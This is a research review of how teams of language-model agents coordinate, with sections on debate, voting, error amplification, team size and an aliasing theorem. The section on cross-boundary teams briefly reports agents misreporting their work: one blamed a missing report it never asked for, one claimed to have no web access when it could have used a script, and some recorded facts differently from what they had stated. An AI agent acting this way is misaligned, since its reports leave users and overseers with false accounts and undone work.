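Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, so discussion corrects a wrong agent twice as often as it misleads a right one. The threshold is then 0.2 / 0.3, or two thirds.

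| Share right at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 64.4% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 71.2% |

The stronger group gets worse, even though each of its agents is hard to mislead, because 80% of them can lose from the discussion and only 20% can gain. Each round moves a group's accuracy 30% of the remaining distance to two thirds. Both groups therefore end up near two thirds wherever they started, and each round changes accuracy less than the one before.

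The derivation assumes that *a* and *b* stay constant no matter how many of the other agents are right. In the model by Choi and colleagues, where agents count the answers they read, a wrong agent is more likely to change its answer when more of the others are right. If *a* equals *cp* and *b* equals *c*(1 − *p*) for some constant *c*, the gains and losses are both *cp*(1 − *p*), so they cancel and the expected accuracy stays the same.

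An outside check can raise the threshold. Suppose agents may change an answer only if the change passes a test that lets through every correction but only one in ten harmful changes. Then *b* falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the threshold rises from 67% to 95%, so discussion would help almost any group.

### What happened to real majorities

Pitre and colleagues recorded how groups of open-weight models changed their answers while debating six sets of questions. They report how often the initial majority was right or wrong and how each debate ended. Dividing those shares gives rates of correction and harm for whole groups, and putting these rates into the formula gives a threshold for each set.

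| Questions | Majority right at first | Group right at the end | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8% | 47.7% | 20% | 5% | 79% |
| HotpotQA (linking facts) | 41.3% | 61.3% | 42% | 12% | 78% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 54.3% | 66.0% | 29% | 3% | 92% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 63.0% | 61% | 5% | 92% |
| MuSiQue (linking facts) | 21.1% | 35.6% | 21% | 8% | 71% |
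| Ethics (moral judgements) | 70.5% | 61.5% | 11% | 17% | 39% |

Groups improved on five of the six sets. On the sixth, the ethics questions, they started far above the threshold and their accuracy fell by nine points. The ethics groups also had the lowest rate of correction and the highest rate of harm, so their high starting accuracy only partly explains the drop.

These gains do not show that the agents' arguments were useful. They are measured against the same group's first answers, and a vote over more samples might have gained as much with the same number of tokens. Some groups could also look up documents, so a correction may have come from new evidence rather than from another agent. The majority answer on MedQA was initially right so rarely that many of those groups may have started without a usable answer.

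When the agents who were right at first were outnumbered, their groups usually overruled them. This happened in 13.5% of debates, while the outnumbered agents changed the outcome in 5.8%. On the ethics questions, the groups overruled them in 29% of debates and followed them in 2%.

### Evidence that no single agent holds

When agents debate ordinary exam questions, they all have access to the same information. Communication is more likely to help when each agent has evidence the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden profile, a design psychologists developed to study human groups.

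On each of 200 questions, five Llama 3.1-8B agents had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Each agent also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right candidate. The group could find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew privately.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
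| Random choice | 25.0% | none |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over 5 answers, no messages | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers, no messages | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate scored 17 points higher (95% interval 12 to 23) than a vote that used almost as many tokens. Adding votes made the result worse because most agents chose the decoy on their own, so each added answer made the decoy more likely to win. Communication beat sampling here, unlike in the equal-token comparisons on shared evidence. But debate's score of 18.2% was still below random choice and far below the 92.5% that one agent reached with about 3% of the tokens.

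The placebo, in which agents read irrelevant messages, scored higher than the real debate. When an agent and its four partners had all chosen the decoy, the agent switched to another candidate only 4.4% of the time in the real debate, compared with 63% in the placebo. The placebo appears to have spread answers across the candidates until they were about as accurate as guessing, while the real messages kept agents on a shared wrong answer. The placebo also used 48% more tokens, so the two conditions differ in more than the content of the messages.

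All the agents mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of questions. This measure is strict because it requires ten separate mentions, so a low figure doesn't mean the agents shared little. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that if the mentions were independent, all ten would occur together in 0.9% of questions. If all ten were also equally likely, the 0.9% figure implies that each occurred in about 62% of questions. The ten mentions cover only six different criteria, so a group could sometimes see all six even when an agent left one out.

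Still, sharing only part of the information can help very little. Suppose three agents each hold a 0 or a 1, chosen at random, and must determine whether the total is odd. An agent that knows only two of the numbers can do no better than guess. The hidden profile task is less extreme, but a few missing criteria may still leave the decoy ahead.

These results may depend partly on the small model. Its score with all the evidence shows that it could weigh the criteria when they were in one place, but it may have been much worse at extracting them from long discussions, which a stronger model might do easily. In the puzzles of Sun and colleagues, where each of two agents saw half the information, pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.93 out of 1. The two results are not directly comparable, because the hidden profile adds shared evidence that points to the wrong answer. Still, given the GPT-5 score,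 it is unsafe to assume that current leading models would also fall below chance.

More private reasoning did not solve the problem in a brief test with DeepSeek-R1 14B. Across 50 questions, the model was always right when one agent had all the evidence and never right when the evidence was split between agents. Private thinking made up 94% of its text and did not inform the other agents.

### Which step breaks most often?

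Agents sometimes fail before they send any messages. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, had its own documents and tools, and could find the others through a directory. Whether an agent contacted anyone depended mostly on the wording of its task. The lead agent usually asked for a missing document if the instructions named the agent that held it, but otherwise it often asked nobody.

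In one legal case, the lead agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it. Another agent in the directory had the report, but the lead agent never contacted that agent. In other runs, the lead agent asked but submitted its work before the replies arrived, and this happened more often in larger teams. Some agents also stated a fact correctly in conversation but then entered something different in the official record.

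Another problem is that no agent in any of the runs fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. One agent said it had no web access because its usual browser tool was switched off, although it could have retrieved pages with a script. The others accepted this, and no agent tried again to access the web.

This finding seems to conflict with a suggestion by Khatua and colleagues that training has made models wary of claims they cannot verify. They think a coding agent ignores its partner's plans because it can't open the partner's files. Both could be correct if agents readily repeat a claim in a report but do not change their own code because of it. No experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

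*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* identifies 20 kinds of failure but makes no claim about how often each occurs. Some of its agents had opposing interests, so withholding information was occasionally right. The best source for frequencies is Pitre and colleagues' collection of 3,211 failed debates. In 94.9% of them, the group failed to recover from an error, and in 83.4% there was a problem with how it reached agreement.

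The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because almost any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover from some error. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. A model labelled the errors in these debates without knowing how they had ended.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
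| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common whether or not the group succeeded. Agents in failed groups more often settled on an answer too soon or kept a mistaken view of the question after others had challenged it. Further rounds often removed simple misreadings, but a wrong view of the question usually lasted until the end. The last row partly reflects the outcome itself, since a group that keeps a wrong view will seldom finish with the right answer.

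The evidence suggests that communication fails at different steps in different kinds of work. When agents are already exchanging messages, as in debates and paired programming, their most common failure is not acting on what they have read. When an agent has to discover for itself that another agent has something useful, the exchange may never begin. In Yadav and colleagues' simulated company, some agents didn't send information even when they were clearly asked for it and had nothing to lose by sharing it.

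### Are agents misjudging their partners?

An agent that reads a message without using it may have a poor idea of what its partner knows or intends. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for such cases among the transcripts that Cemri and colleagues had labelled as misalignment between agents. They kept a transcript only if an agent acted without taking into account a partner's identifiable role, belief or piece of knowledge. The transcript also had to show what a better action would have been and yield a question with a reasonably clear answer.

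Ishfaq and Melo set aside 258 transcripts in which the "partner" was a program that ran code and so had no beliefs to misjudge. Of the 242 transcripts they then examined, only 39 met their strict conditions for showing that an agent had misunderstood its partner. In one, a supervisor agent used passwords when the agent responsible for a music service needed an access token. A label of misalignment is therefore weak evidence of such a misunderstanding, although the conditions also exclude real cases that are hard to turn into a question.

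They then tried to train a small model on the 39 cases. The training barely changed the model, so it passed the same 2 of 28 test questions before and after. Whether agents can learn to track their partners from examples like these remains untested.

### When messages do help

In CooperBench, merge conflicts were less common when agents planned early and mentioned specific details. When an agent stated a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. The difference held at seven of eight difficulty levels. Runs without conflicts also averaged 32.6 references to specific line numbers, against 22.5 in runs with conflicts, and contained more plans per question. Khatua and colleagues did not experimentally vary how agents communicated, so better-organised agents may both communicate this way and avoid conflicts.

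Still, such messages plausibly work because the receiver can act on them at once without understanding its partner's design. An agent that reads "I will edit only lines 100 to 140" can avoid those lines. A message sent at the start also arrives before the receiver has written code that it would need to undo. Explicit confirmation by both agents also distinguished successful divisions of work, because each agent then knew that the other had read the plan, but such exchanges were rare.

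Messages about what the code does can also help, as the scripted notices of Xia and colleagues did. Each notice described a finished change, so an agent could not make it false by failing to follow through, as could happen with the progress reports in CooperBench.

Giving agents new evidence can reduce failures more than having them exchange more messages. When Pitre and colleagues let groups of debating agents search for documents, the failure rate on questions that require linking several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Searching reduced both early agreement and misunderstandings of the question. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect, and appointing a leader did not lower the overall failure rate.

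When agents start with different information, one direct solution is to pool it in one place. In *CoCoBench* (2026), models plan actions for several agents that share a physical task. Communication generally helped when each agent decided for itself, but it recovered only part of the performance lost by not having a single planner that could see the combined state.

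## Does adding agents reduce failures?

Developers add agents either to have several attempt the same question, so that one agent's mistake matters less, or to divide a job that is too large or too slow for a single agent. When the job is divided, each new agent also produces another part that has to fit with the rest. Adding the same number of agents can therefore lower the failure rate in one system and raise it in another.

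### Voting and fitting together

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

*10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.84*.

At 40% each, the same vote falls to 32%, as shown earlier.

Now suppose the agents write parts of one program, and every pair of parts must be compatible. Among *n* agents there are *n(n − 1)/2* pairs. If each pair is compatible 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole program works with probability

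*0.98<sup>n(n − 1)/2</sup>*.

At a failure rate of 2% per pair, four agents (6 pairs) succeed 89% of the time and ten agents (45 pairs) succeed 40% of the time. For ten agents to do as well as four, the failure rate per pair would have to fall to about 0.27%.

Both calculations assume that agents answer independently, but real agents do not. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a simple model of shared mistakes. With probability *ρ*, all the agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise they answer independently. The table applies this model with *ρ* = 0.5, close to the 0.49 that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured among samples from one small language model. The fourth column uses the earlier formula for the effective number of independent samples.

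| Agents | Vote, independent errors | Vote, correlation 0.5 | Effective voters, correlation 0.5 | All pairs compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 1.7 | 82% |
| 15 | 95% | 82% | 1.9 | 12% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% | 1.9 | 0.2% |

With this much correlation, adding agents cannot raise the vote's accuracy above 85%, because half the time the whole group is only as reliable as one agent.

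Correlation has the opposite effect on the pairwise calculation, making the whole team more likely to succeed. Suppose a careless agent is incompatible with every other agent, and all other pairs are compatible. If 98% of pairs are compatible, each agent must be careful about 99% of the time, so ten agents all succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 40% if pairs failed independently. An experimenter who measures a 2% failure rate per pair therefore also needs to know whether failures cluster to estimate how often a large team will fail.

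### Which tasks resemble which calculation?

Exam questions resemble the voting calculation, because every agent can attempt the whole question and the agents' answers don't have to be compatible. Parallel programming resembles the pairwise calculation. In the pricing example, a third agent that adds a discount function could break A's caching rule, B's bulk update or both, and voting on its patches wouldn't reveal the fault. Many jobs fit neither calculation. For example, Anthropic's search agents each looked up the board members of different companies, so their findings didn't have to be compatible.

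Real teams often fall between these cases. When Khatua and colleagues enlarged their CooperBench teams from two coding agents, success fell to 46.5% with three agents and 30.0% with four. This drop was faster than it would have been if only the individual features mattered. But if every pair had to succeed independently at the two-agent rate, success would have been lower still, at 32% and 10%. Some pairs of features probably interact and others don't.

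### "More agents is all you need"

*More Agents Is All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the claim that adding agents helps. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes it, the method draws independent answers and takes a majority vote, and accuracy rises with the number of "agents". No agent reads another's output, so under the rule in *PACE* they count as samples rather than agents. The result is good evidence for voting, but not evidence about whether agents can coordinate their work.

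Kim and colleagues accept that voting improves results on short, self-contained problems. They argue that tasks with many steps are different, because agents act on diverging views of the situation and an early error can persist to the end instead of being outvoted. Their experiment is the largest test of this idea, and most current advice on when to add agents draws on it.

### The 260 configurations

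Kim and colleagues ran the five arrangements from the first section on six benchmarks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, which gives 180 + 80 = 260 configurations. Teams normally had three workers, and an orchestrator if the arrangement required one. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout.

The table shows the average single-agent score and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

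| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (analysing companies) | 34.9% | Orchestrator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Peer to peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks, 16 tools) | 62.9% | Peer to peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Orchestrator, −19.2% |
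| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%, which conceals gains and losses of more than half the single agent's score.

The transcripts suggest why the extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and crafted the item in three turns. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory that everyone could already see to another, and the crafting to a third, though only the crafting was necessary. In the finance tasks, workers could study news, official filings and business operations separately, and the orchestrator then combined their findings.

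Teams of independent agents came last on five of the six benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because these teams didn't vote. Software joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

### Was the compute equal?

Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. Other figures in the paper show that the match was loose. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while three workers under an orchestrator could each take 3 in each of 5 rounds, or 45 in total. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns, independent teams 11.4 and orchestrated teams 27.7. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per token as orchestrated teams. Since their success rates were almost identical (46.6% and 46.3%), the orchestrated teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

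Under the *PACE* rule, a team that loses despite using more compute, as in PlanCraft, has shown no benefit from communication. It is unclear whether communication produced the finance gain, because the extra turns alone might have produced it.

The agents in the independent teams exchanged no messages, yet these teams raised the finance score by about 20 percentage points. The orchestrated teams raised it by 28, but took more than twice as many turns as the independent teams. Most of the gain was therefore available without communication. Adding agents clearly helped here, but mainly by letting more of them search.

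### What does error amplification measure?

The figure that people most often quote from this study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times under an orchestrator. The paper has two measures of this name. Task-level amplification is

*share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails*.

Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks overall. A team that failed every task would therefore have 1.87 times the single-agent failure rate, and no team could reach 17.2 times. The average success rates give a ratio of about 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for orchestrated ones.

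The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates, based on the tokens in each transcript, of how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause. The corresponding estimates are 7.8 for peer-to-peer teams and 5.1 for hybrids. The ordering suggests that a checking step limits the spread of errors, but 17.2 does not mean that seventeen times as many tasks failed.

It is also doubtful that the trace-level measure tracks coordination failures as this report defines them. Kim and colleagues separately classified the errors in their transcripts, and one class consists of misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents whose records no longer match.

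| Error rate | Independent | Orchestrator | Peer to peer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Leaving out known context | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | not given |
| Self-contradiction | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | not given |

Independent agents have the highest trace-level amplification but no coordination failures in this classification, since they never interact. Their problem is duplicated mistakes that go unchecked. The hybrid's coordination failure rate is nearly seven times that of the plain orchestrator, and the main difference between them is that the hybrid's workers can also message one another. An orchestrator therefore seems to remove more individual errors than it adds coordination failures, but extra communication channels can undo part of that benefit.

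In the study's regression, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on performance by itself (*p* = 0.66). It mattered more where single agents were already strong, and this interaction remained significant under a stricter test (*p* = 0.03). However, the paper uses one amplification value per arrangement across all benchmarks, so the regression can't easily separate amplification from other differences among the five arrangements.

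### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues also report that added agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They derived this from a regression that predicts a system's score from 19 quantities, including the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's score on the same benchmark. Two terms matter here. In standardised units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the effect of more agents is

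*0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent score)*.

The predicted effect of adding agents is zero when the single-agent score is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which the paper converts to about 45%. The regression predicts that more agents help below that score and hurt above it.

A single percentage makes the crossing point look much more certain than it is. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Varying the estimate alone over that range would put the crossing point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

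The second coefficient is fragile too. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be correlated. When the researchers allowed for this, the *p*-value of the −0.236 coefficient rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The coefficient on the single agent's score itself did remain significant, and it is positive. It shows that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well, but not that teams stop helping there.

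The full regression explains only 37.3% of the variation in scores on configurations held out from the fit (*R²* = 0.373). A simpler version with only model capability, tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so the coordination measures together add little. The full regression still correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, against 20% for random choice. It did worse on three newer language models tested on web research, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a score of 56%. The hybrids scored 39% to 44%, and a different arrangement scored highest each time.

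Some results also changed as the study added benchmarks. With the first four, coordination overhead appeared to rise sharply with the number of tools (coefficient −0.162, *p* < 0.001). With all six, the coefficient shrinks to −0.033 and is no longer significant. Figures quoted from an early version may therefore not match the current ones.

The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That is a fair description. A rule of thumb can be useful without a precise theory behind it, but how useful this one is depends on how well it predicts.

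### Does the threshold predict new results?

The best evidence for the rule is Kim and colleagues' check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%), the rule was right about whether the best of the four kinds of team beat the single agent.

This check is easier to pass than it looks. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so it is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and the best of four such scores will often beat a single one by luck. This favours the rule below 45%, where it predicts a gain, but works against it above 45%. When the average of all four teams replaces the best team, the rule is still correct in 13 of the 16 cases. The three misses are all command-line tasks where the single agent was weak and the average team did not improve on it. The rule's warning against adding agents to a strong one holds up better,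 since the average team did worse than the single agent in all seven cases at or above 45%.

The other problem is that a low score on a small test is partly bad luck. A single agent and a team might each solve 45% of tasks in the long run. On a 20-task test, the single agent would still sometimes score 35%, making the team look 10 points better on average, and sometimes 55%, making the team look 10 points worse. Two equally good systems would therefore produce the pattern the rule describes.

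The effect of adding agents seems to depend at least as much on how far the task divides into separate parts as on the single agent's score. Across the six benchmarks, single agents scored almost the same on finance (34.9%) and command-line tasks (34.4%), but an orchestrated team raised the finance score by 81% and lowered the command-line score by 19%, so the single agent's score cannot fully explain the results.

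In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule in customer service, which the original study did not cover. An agent served a customer, played by another model, while following the written policy of an airline, retailer or telephone company. Each multi-agent team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that made all the tool calls, and a policy advisor. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. They capped the number of tokens each team could write, based on how many the single agent used.

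The teams scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, they scored 13 and 22 points lower. With the cap removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens. In one case near 45%, the team and the single agent tied, but the team scored 10 points higher when a different model played the customer.

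The result is evidence against expecting a gain below 45%, but it leaves open whether the benefit of a team declines as the single agent improves. The estimated slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so the decline could be steep or absent.

The team also had a coordination failure. Its orchestrator planned changes to the database without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. About three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it, so the team might have lost by less with a better-informed orchestrator.

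Results on questions that require linking several facts give another reason for caution. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, single agents averaged about 42% at larger budgets, which is below the threshold, but no kind of team averaged higher.

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) also reports large gains from teams on questions of this type. Llama 3 8B working alone scored 80% on two-step questions and 0% on four-step ones, while teams scored between 60% and 100%. Models that did better alone gained proportionally more from a team, the opposite of what the 45% rule predicts. Teams also make more model calls than one agent does, so these gains may not come from coordination.

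The two patterns are compatible if teams help most when models are of intermediate ability. A model may be too weak to use another agent's work, and Yang and Shi cite research that found this limit in small models. A very strong model has few failures left to remove. The intermediate range would then depend on the task, so a single threshold of 45% would fit only some benchmarks.

### Teams of up to nine

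Most of the 260 configurations compare one agent with a team of three or four, so they provide little evidence about larger teams. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents and then declined. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in peer-to-peer teams and gained little beyond five agents under an orchestrator.

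These results sit awkwardly with another claim in the paper, that teams hit a hard limit at three or four agents. That claim comes from a formula for the number of turns that *n* agents take,

*2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>*.

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent taking 7.2 turns could average 667 tokens per turn, while ten agents would have 31, barely enough for a sentence. This suggests that a fixed budget can become too small as a team grows. But the formula was fitted to averages for the five arrangements, so it mixes the effect of team size with the effect of how the team communicates. With three agents, for example, independent teams took 11 turns and peer-to-peer teams took 26.

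Adding agents does not worsen performance in every design. In the simulated company of Yadav and colleagues, going from 10 to 20 agents raised total output for most models. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents in a system that shares messages differently.

Mixing models is a small test of the two calculations at the start of this section. Different models should make less similar mistakes, which helps a vote, but they may also work in different ways, which makes their work harder to fit together. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed peer-to-peer teams, which discuss and then vote, scored 2 points higher on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower. Both results are in the expected direction, but every mixed team replaced some strong agents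 with weaker ones, which could explain much of the loss under an orchestrator.

### When many agents beat one with the same budget

A developer with a fixed budget can give it all to one agent or divide it among many. Liu and colleagues derive a condition under which dividing it is better on yes-or-no questions. They measure performance as bias, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An agent that is right 52% of the time has a bias of 0.04.

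A weak agent given compute *x* has a bias of roughly *kx<sup>β</sup>*, where *β* describes how quickly one agent improves with compute. If *β* is 0.2, doubling the compute increases the bias by about 15% (2<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 1.15).

The agents form a tree. Small groups vote, each group passes its result up as one vote, and groups of those results vote again. In a tree that works, *N* agents multiply the bias by *N<sup>s</sup>*, where *s* describes how well the organisation amplifies a weak signal. If *N* agents divide a budget *B* equally, the final bias is

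*k(B/N)<sup>β</sup> × N<sup>s</sup> = kB<sup>β</sup> × N<sup>s − β</sup>*.

The theory's main condition is that *s* must be greater than *β*, because the right-hand side grows with *N* only in that case. Dividing the budget among agents helps when organisation amplifies the signal faster than the same compute would improve a single agent.

A majority vote among three independent, barely reliable agents multiplies their bias toward the correct answer by 1.5. Three layers of these votes use 27 agents and multiply the bias by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The table shows what happens when the agents share mistakes or misread one another's votes.

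| Condition | Bias multiplied per layer by | *s* | Accuracy of 27 agents that are each right 52% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no misreading | 1.5 | 0.37 | 56.7% |
| Errors correlated at 0.5, no misreading | 1.25 | 0.20 | 53.9% |
| Independent errors, 1 vote in 10 misread | 1.2 | 0.17 | 53.5% |
| Independent errors, 1 vote in 5 misread | 0.9 | below 0 | 51.5% |

In the last row, each layer loses more through misreading than it gains from voting, so the tree does worse than one of its agents alone, and adding layers brings it closer to a coin toss. The phase transition in the paper's title is the change from growth to collapse, which happens when the multiplier falls below 1. For groups of three with independent errors, this occurs when agents misread more than one vote in six.

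Avoiding collapse is not enough to justify using a team. When errors are correlated at 0.5, the tree amplifies the signal, but *s* is only 0.20, so a single agent with *β* above 0.20 would make better use of the whole budget.

Multi-agent systems need layers only because a model can read a limited amount of text. The data processing argument implies that an agent that could read every message would gain nothing from intermediaries. An agent with room for 100,000 tokens can combine at most 50 messages of 2,000 tokens each, so a larger group needs intermediate agents. Longer messages are easier to interpret correctly, but an agent can combine fewer of them.

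The formula applies only while the agents are barely better than chance, and amplification slows as accuracy rises. This agrees with the finding that strong single agents gain little from a team, but it does not imply a threshold at 45%. Liu and colleagues tested their boundaries in simulations built on the theory's assumptions and used Kim and colleagues' results as outside support. A stronger test would be to measure *β*, the correlation and the misreading rate for real agents, and predict which teams will succeed before running them.

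The theory also assumes that every agent answers the same question. It extends the voting calculation to agents that share mistakes and misread messages, but it doesn't model conflicts between separate pieces of work, such as two patches that are each correct alone but break each other when combined.

### Groups of up to 512

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, tracked how work spread through groups of 8 to 512 agents on question-answering, coding, planning and reasoning tasks, recording more than 1.5 million interactions. They treated each intermediate statement as a claim that other agents could revise, contradict, break into subtasks or merge with other claims. A cascade is everything that follows from one original claim.

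In the pricing service, agent A might claim that every price change must clear the cache. Agent B contradicts this because it expects cached prices to expire. A third agent then delegates a speed test, and two more revise the rule. These steps form one cascade, which is useful only if someone eventually merges the results into a single rule.

Most cascades were short, but the largest contained 1,320 events. The sizes of cascades with more than eight events roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.22, up to a cutoff. Without the cutoff, cascades of more than 100 events would be only about 17 times rarer than those of more than 10, and the largest 1% of these cascades would contain about 44% of their events. The cutoff makes the true share smaller, but a few long cascades still account for a disproportionate part of the interaction.

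Agents kept returning to claims that had already attracted attention, more so in larger groups, so work became concentrated in a minority of agents. In large groups, the most active tenth of participating agents did about 34% of the work, although all the agents ran on the same model with the same prompt.

The growth rates in the paper imply that as groups grew from 8 agents to 512, the largest cascade became about 34 times as large, while the largest merge became only about six times as large. The rate at which cascades led to merges fell from 0.21 in small groups with short cascades to 0.07 in the largest cascades in groups of 512. Large groups may therefore fail to coordinate because no agent combines the parts quickly enough, even when each agent does its own part.

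Success was highest at moderate levels of interaction, and 68% of the runs with the most intense interaction failed. Those failures contained more contradictions and fewer merges than the successes. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents are likely to argue longer about a problem they can't solve. Venkatesh and Cui also gave larger groups larger sets of linked tasks, so part of the growth in cascades comes from the extra work. The models they name, such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, are small and old, although stronger models in the study produced longer cascades.

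## Which coordination failures can no amount of reasoning remove?

An experiment in which more compute did not help a team cannot rule out that a larger budget or a stronger model would have helped. For some failures, a short proof can. Suppose a pricing service stores prices as numbers without a unit, and agent B has to enter a new price of 80 dollars in a data file. Agent A, whose edits B cannot see, may have switched the whole service from dollars to cents. B must enter 8,000 if A has switched and 80 if not. B's own files look the same either way, so no amount of reasoning can ensure that B enters the right number.

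### The aliasing theorem

Heng (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Global Coherence*. An agent can always act validly if and only if all the situations that look alike to it share at least one valid action. Situations look alike when they produce the same observation, which is called aliasing.

To put this formally, let *x* be a complete situation, including everything the other agents have done. Let *Ω(x)* be what the agent observes, which for a language model is the text in its context, and let *C(x)* be the set of actions that are valid in *x*. A policy *π* assigns one action to each observation. A policy whose action *π(Ω(x))* is valid in every situation exists exactly when, for every observation *y*,

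*C(x₁) ∩ C(x₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅*,

where *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are all the situations that produce *y*.

If such a policy exists, the one action it assigns to *y* must be valid in every situation that can produce *y*, so those situations share a valid action. Conversely, if for each observation the situations that can produce it share a valid action, a policy can pick one such action each time and will always act validly.

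The condition is about actions, so there are many facts an agent can safely not know. In the original pricing example, reusing the existing update function works whether or not A adds a cache, and longer reasoning may help B find such an action. In the dollars-and-cents example, no action works for both units, so longer reasoning can't find one.

### What a guess can achieve

An agent that chooses at random can sometimes be right, and the proof extends to show how often. Suppose *k* situations look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent chooses with the same probabilities in all of them, because it sees the same thing. If *pᵢ* is the probability that its choice is valid in situation *i*, then

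*p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ ≤ 1*,

since no action counts towards two situations. The smallest of these probabilities is therefore at most 1/*k*, and an even random choice achieves exactly that. B can guarantee a success rate of 1/2 if A may have switched to cents, and only 1/3 if A may also have switched to tenths of a cent.

Guessing works better when the same action is valid in more than one case. If one of three servers is down and agent B must pick a working one without knowing which is down, any fixed choice fails in one of the three cases, but a random choice has a two-in-three chance of success whichever server is down.

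The 1/*k* limit applies to the worst case, or to the average when all the situations are equally likely. In practice some situations are more common than others. If A changes the unit in one project out of ten, an agent that always enters 80 is right 90% of the time. Reasoning can improve the agent's guess, for example by working out which change a developer would probably make, but it can't guarantee that the guess is right.

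### Agents that only talk to one another

The theorem still applies after adding agents if they only talk among themselves. Each message depends only on what its sender has observed and on earlier messages, so the whole conversation depends only on what the agents have observed between them. If two situations look the same to the whole group, its conversation and final action will be the same in both. Randomising does not help, because the same argument applies for any given set of random choices. This is close to the data processing argument about messages and context, but it concerns valid actions instead of information about an answer.

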